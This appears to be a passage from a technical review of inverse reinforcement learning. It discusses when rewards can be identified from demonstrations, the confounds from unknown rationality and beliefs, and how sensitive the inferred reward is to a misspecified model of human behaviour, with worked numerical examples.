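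The researchers could see which values of c worked in the maze because they had a hand-written reward to compare with. Someone deploying a fruit-picking robot would not have one. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance where it may explore. Demonstrations by people who are missing the same knowledge the agent is missing, such as fruit pickers in thick gloves, would be a better source of information. How often they turned the fruit would be evidence about how much turning it lowers the reward.

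### Reporting every compatible reward

An analyst who doesn't trust the conditional prior can report every reward that fits the data. Amin and Singh do this for a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. They keep all rewards within stated limits that make the observed policies optimal in every environment. For economic models of repeated choice, Andriy Norets and Xun Tang combine a posterior for the choice probabilities with the set of payoffs compatible with those probabilities.

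The set needs no conditional prior, but it can depend heavily on the limits on the rewards. Any k and d fit the 50/50 demonstrator. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, d must lie between −1.05 and 1.05, and the probability of "stay" in A after the swap lies between 0.13 and 0.87. If the limits are −10 and 10, that probability can be almost anything from 0 to 1.

As with the full set of priors, the report leaves out evidence from elsewhere unless that evidence rules out some rewards, and an agent that has to act needs a further rule. With limits of −1 and 1, remaining in A or moving to B could each fall short of the best plan by up to about 19. Always choosing "stay", which alternates between the states, could fall short by at most about 10. A cautious agent would therefore alternate, although alternating is best only if d is zero or very close to it.

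Another option is to define one reward in the class as the target. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one with a least-squares rule and proves how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. However, the selected reward need not be the demonstrator's own.

Sometimes an agent needs to know only the set of compatible rewards. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward compatible with the observed demonstrators leads to the best policy in a particular new environment. They applied it to a grid with 400 states and changing wind. The demonstrators could not control the wind, so no number of them could identify the reward. But after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators added no information, and any compatible reward gave the right policy for a new pattern. In a model of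 a firm's investment decisions, the combined matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification, but the analyst could still predict the firm's behaviour when its productivity became much more volatile.

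## Unknown rationality and beliefs of the demonstrator

So far, the analyst has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. With real people, the analyst has to infer that too, and many more explanations then fit the same behaviour.

### Strong preferences or reliable choices

Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses repeatedly between two options, and the first is worth D more to them than the second. They pick the first with log-odds βD, where β is the reliability number α from earlier formulas, now unknown. Even unlimited data on their choices reveal only the product βD. If the log-odds are 2, so that they pick the first option 88% of the time, they might care a lot and choose carelessly (D = 2, β = 1) or care less and choose carefully (D = 0.5, β = 4).

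Suppose the analyst thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and gives D a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Given log-odds of 2, the odds of β = 4 against β = 1 are

¼ × exp(−0.5²/2s²) / exp(−2²/2s²) = ¼ × exp(1.875/s²).

The exponentials compare the prior densities at D = 0.5 and D = 2. The factor of ¼ arises because, when β is 4, a small range of log-odds around 2 corresponds to a range of D a quarter as wide.

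| Prior standard deviation of D | Probability that β is 4 | Posterior mean of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 62% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 24% | 1.65 |
| Very large | 20% | 1.70 |

The probability that β is 4 started at 50%. The choices look like evidence that the person is reliable with s = 1 and careless with s = 3. But the prior on D determines whether this probability rises or falls, and by how much.

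This doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to know which option the person prefers, since D is positive either way. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that assuming the wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, so the ranking of policies stays correct. The size of D matters when someone has to weigh it against something else. Suppose two flatmates disagree about whether to keep a window open, and each picks their preferred setting 88% of the time when alone. If the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 4, the first cares four times as much, even though their choices are equally consistent.

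A payment for choosing the first option would let the analyst separate β from D, provided the analyst knows what the payment is worth to the person. If it is worth one unit of reward, the log-odds become β(D + 1), which is 3 if β is 1 and 6 if β is 4.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

A single number β cannot describe the variety of people's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore allows any relation between reward and behaviour. It calls this relation a planner, which is a function from rewards to policies. The structural parameter is now the pair of planner and reward, and the reduced-form parameter is still the policy.

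"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. So if the planner could be anything, behaviour can't rule out any reward. Three of the planner-reward pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly are especially simple.

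| Planner | Reward | What the person would be like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Always does what they like least |

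The second pair resembles the earlier rule that used the logarithm of the policy as the reward.

Demonstrations from a second environment could identify a reward up to a constant if the demonstrator is known to be soft-optimal, but not if the demonstrator's rationality is unknown. In every environment, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. An analyst couldn't tell them apart even by offering a payment without knowing that the person likes receiving it.

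The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

#### Preferring simple explanations

A natural remedy is a prior that favours simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that the three pairs in the table are about as simple as any pair that fits:

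1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.
2. Run its planner on its reward, which gives the policy.
3. Build any of the three pairs from the policy, which takes only a few more lines of code.

Each of the three pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Similarly, flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour and its opposite are about equally simple.

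"About" allows for large differences in prior probability here. If that probability halves with each extra bit of program, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived language the sensible pair would be the shortest of all. But simplicity gives little reason to prefer maximising over minimising, since a program that searches for the largest value is no shorter than one that searches for the smallest.

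Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the three in the table, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of each such effect. The problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

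### Ordinary knowledge about people

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They reply that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. They see identifying a minimal set of these as the way forward.

In Bayesian terms, a normative assumption is part of the conditional prior of the planner and reward given the policy. Using one is legitimate, just as it was legitimate to use an earlier survey to estimate how many people with missing HIV results were infected. It is reasonable to dismiss the idea that a person who eats every day hates food and is bad at avoiding it. But the survey had traced and tested people, whereas nobody has measured a reward directly. Agreement between observers shows that they share a prior, but that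 prior could still be wrong.

The prior matters more when both explanations are ordinary. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may enjoy smoking, or may want to stop and be unable to. Suppose an analyst gives these explanations probabilities of 70% and 30%, and both predict the same purchases. The probabilities will still be 70% and 30% after ten years of purchases. An assistant that acts on the more likely explanation will keep supplying cigarettes. If the person actually wants to stop, the assistant will still predict the purchases correctly, so the purchases will provide no evidence of its mistake.

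Other evidence could help, such as whether the person would pay for an app that blocks cigarette orders. But the two explanations predict different answers only if the analyst makes an assumption about how someone who wants to stop would plan ahead.

### What the demonstrator believes

A person can also choose well given false beliefs. Suppose someone with β = 1 either walks to a café or stays at home. They think the café is open with probability q, and coffee is worth D to them, so the log-odds of going are qD. If the log-odds are 2, coffee is worth 4 to someone who thinks the café is open half the time, and 2 to someone who thinks it is always open. If an assistant could fetch coffee for certain, but doing so uses up 3 units of utility, it should do so only for the first person.

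Telling both how often the café is open could distinguish them. If they learn that it is open half the time, the first still goes 88% of the time, while the second now goes 73%.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. It compares the number of unknowns with the number of probabilities that behaviour reveals. In the earlier grid with 100 states and 5 actions, the policy supplied 400 independent probabilities to determine 500 reward values. If the person's beliefs about where each action leads are also unknown, they add 49,500 unknowns, and an unknown discount rate adds one more.

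Economists usually remove the beliefs from the list by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the analyst can then estimate from the data. In the café example, this assumption gives D = 4 whether or not the person knows the opening hours. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that "model-free" methods also make it. These methods never estimate the transition probabilities explicitly, but they treat the transitions in the data as the ones the person expected.

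One can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, one can infer from where players serve how they think each direction affects their chance of winning. The study attributes the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This approach works for tennis because the rules set the goal, but someone studying a courier or a smoker is trying to find out what the goal is.

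Rawat and Rust note that there is little work on inferring the rewards of people who choose suboptimally, or on whether such people plan badly or hold false beliefs. They are more optimistic about cases in which the identifying assumptions are roughly right. They cite models that economists estimated on the control group of a field experiment, which then accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. This tests the assumptions because the treatment changed people's circumstances, but it can't test an assumption that makes no difference in either group.

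#### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment at the same time. They assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal given those beliefs. For each observed step from state s through action a to state s′, their objective adds two terms:

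log π(a | s) + λ log P(s′ | s, a).

Here π is the policy implied by the reward and the beliefs, and P is the probability that the demonstrator is assumed to have assigned to what happened next. A large λ expresses confidence that the demonstrator understands the environment. Wei and colleagues explain that without such a term, one could not distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They say their prior reduces this problem "to some extent".

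The first test of the method used a grid of 25 squares, where the expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. From 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, the method gives each square a probability of being the goal. The true probability is 100% for the final corner.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate the environment first, then the reward | 36% |
| Joint estimate, λ = 0.001 | 21% |
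| Joint estimate, λ = 0.5 | 43% |
| Joint estimate, λ = 10 | 41% |

With λ = 0.001, the estimated beliefs included diagonal moves that the grid doesn't allow, mostly towards the goal, so the method explained the expert's route partly as wishful thinking. Larger values of λ made such moves rarer.

Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on simulated walking and running robots, using ten expert demonstrations per robot. These versions beat the competing methods in six of nine settings. With a high λ, the method fits the environment where it has data and assumes the worst elsewhere, which keeps the robot away from unfamiliar situations.

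These results show that the method produces good behaviour when the expert understands the environment. A high λ was the right prior in these experiments because the experts had no false beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

The prior is also stronger than it looks because it contains one term for each observed step, so its weight grows with the data. If the reward can be any function of state and action, every set of beliefs has a reward that explains the policy perfectly, so the first term in the objective doesn't favour any beliefs over others. With plenty of data, any λ above zero then makes the estimated beliefs match the true transitions, even if the demonstrator believed something else. In the grid, the reward depended only on the square, so the expert's choices provided some evidence about beliefs.

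### When the behavioural model is fixed but wrong

Most methods avoid these difficulties by fixing the behavioural model in advance. In the first example, an analyst who fixes β at 1 becomes certain that D is 2, and one who fixes it at 4 becomes certain that D is 0.5. Both models fit the choices perfectly. The posterior is sharp because the analyst gave every other value of β zero probability.

A wrong model can also lead to the wrong kind of reward. Most methods assume exponential discounting, which has a constant discount rate. Psychological experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying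 the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

An analyst who assumes exponential discounting can't explain the purchase of a gym membership by saying that the person planned to exercise and later changed their plan, so the analyst will probably conclude that the person enjoys owning the membership. Using the right discount function wouldn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any non-exponential way, their behaviour generally provides too little information about the reward to determine the correct optimal policy.

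#### How much do small errors matter?

We will never have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In their longer analysis of misspecification, which is pessimistic, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that, for all the standard models of the demonstrator, an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the environment can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more.

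Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can lead to large errors under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. This second result is less alarming. With β = 1, a person with D = 0.01 picks the first option 50.25% of the time, and a person with D = −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but neither loses much if an assistant confuses them. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards are unlikely.

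Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a throttle, they slightly change the demonstrator's probability density by adding narrow spikes at exactly the recorded actions. This barely changes the behaviour but leads to a very different inferred reward. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

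They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the true policy and the assumed one.

The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change. So under this assumption, called strong log-concavity, a better model of the demonstrator gives a smaller bound on the error.

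The experiments used simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task, as well as recordings of ten people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. In each case, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's real behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024) object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, which can be small even if the rewards rank policies in opposite ways. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails and warn that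 relying on the bound in such a case could be catastrophic.

The uniqueness objection seems decisive for partially identified rewards. Along an unidentified direction, the log probability of every action stays constant, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The experiments avoided this problem because each had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. They are good evidence that better models help when the analyst knows almost everything about the form of the reward.

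The two-state example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the 50/50 demonstrator has a discount rate of 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.89. The analyst's model still fits perfectly for any d, the difference in soft value between the two states. A soft-optimal agent that uses the inferred reward with the correct discount rate has log-odds of 0.01d of staying in A, whereas the demonstrator's are zero. With d = 1, the agent stays 50.25% of the time and the mistake is harmless, but with d = 500 it stays more than 99% of the time.

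Skalse and Abate's worst case allows values of d like 500. Under the earlier prior, with independent standard normal rewards, d has a standard deviation of about 0.75, so such values are practically impossible. An analyst who relies on a nearly correct model therefore also relies on the conditional prior to keep d small, and the demonstrations can't check that prior.
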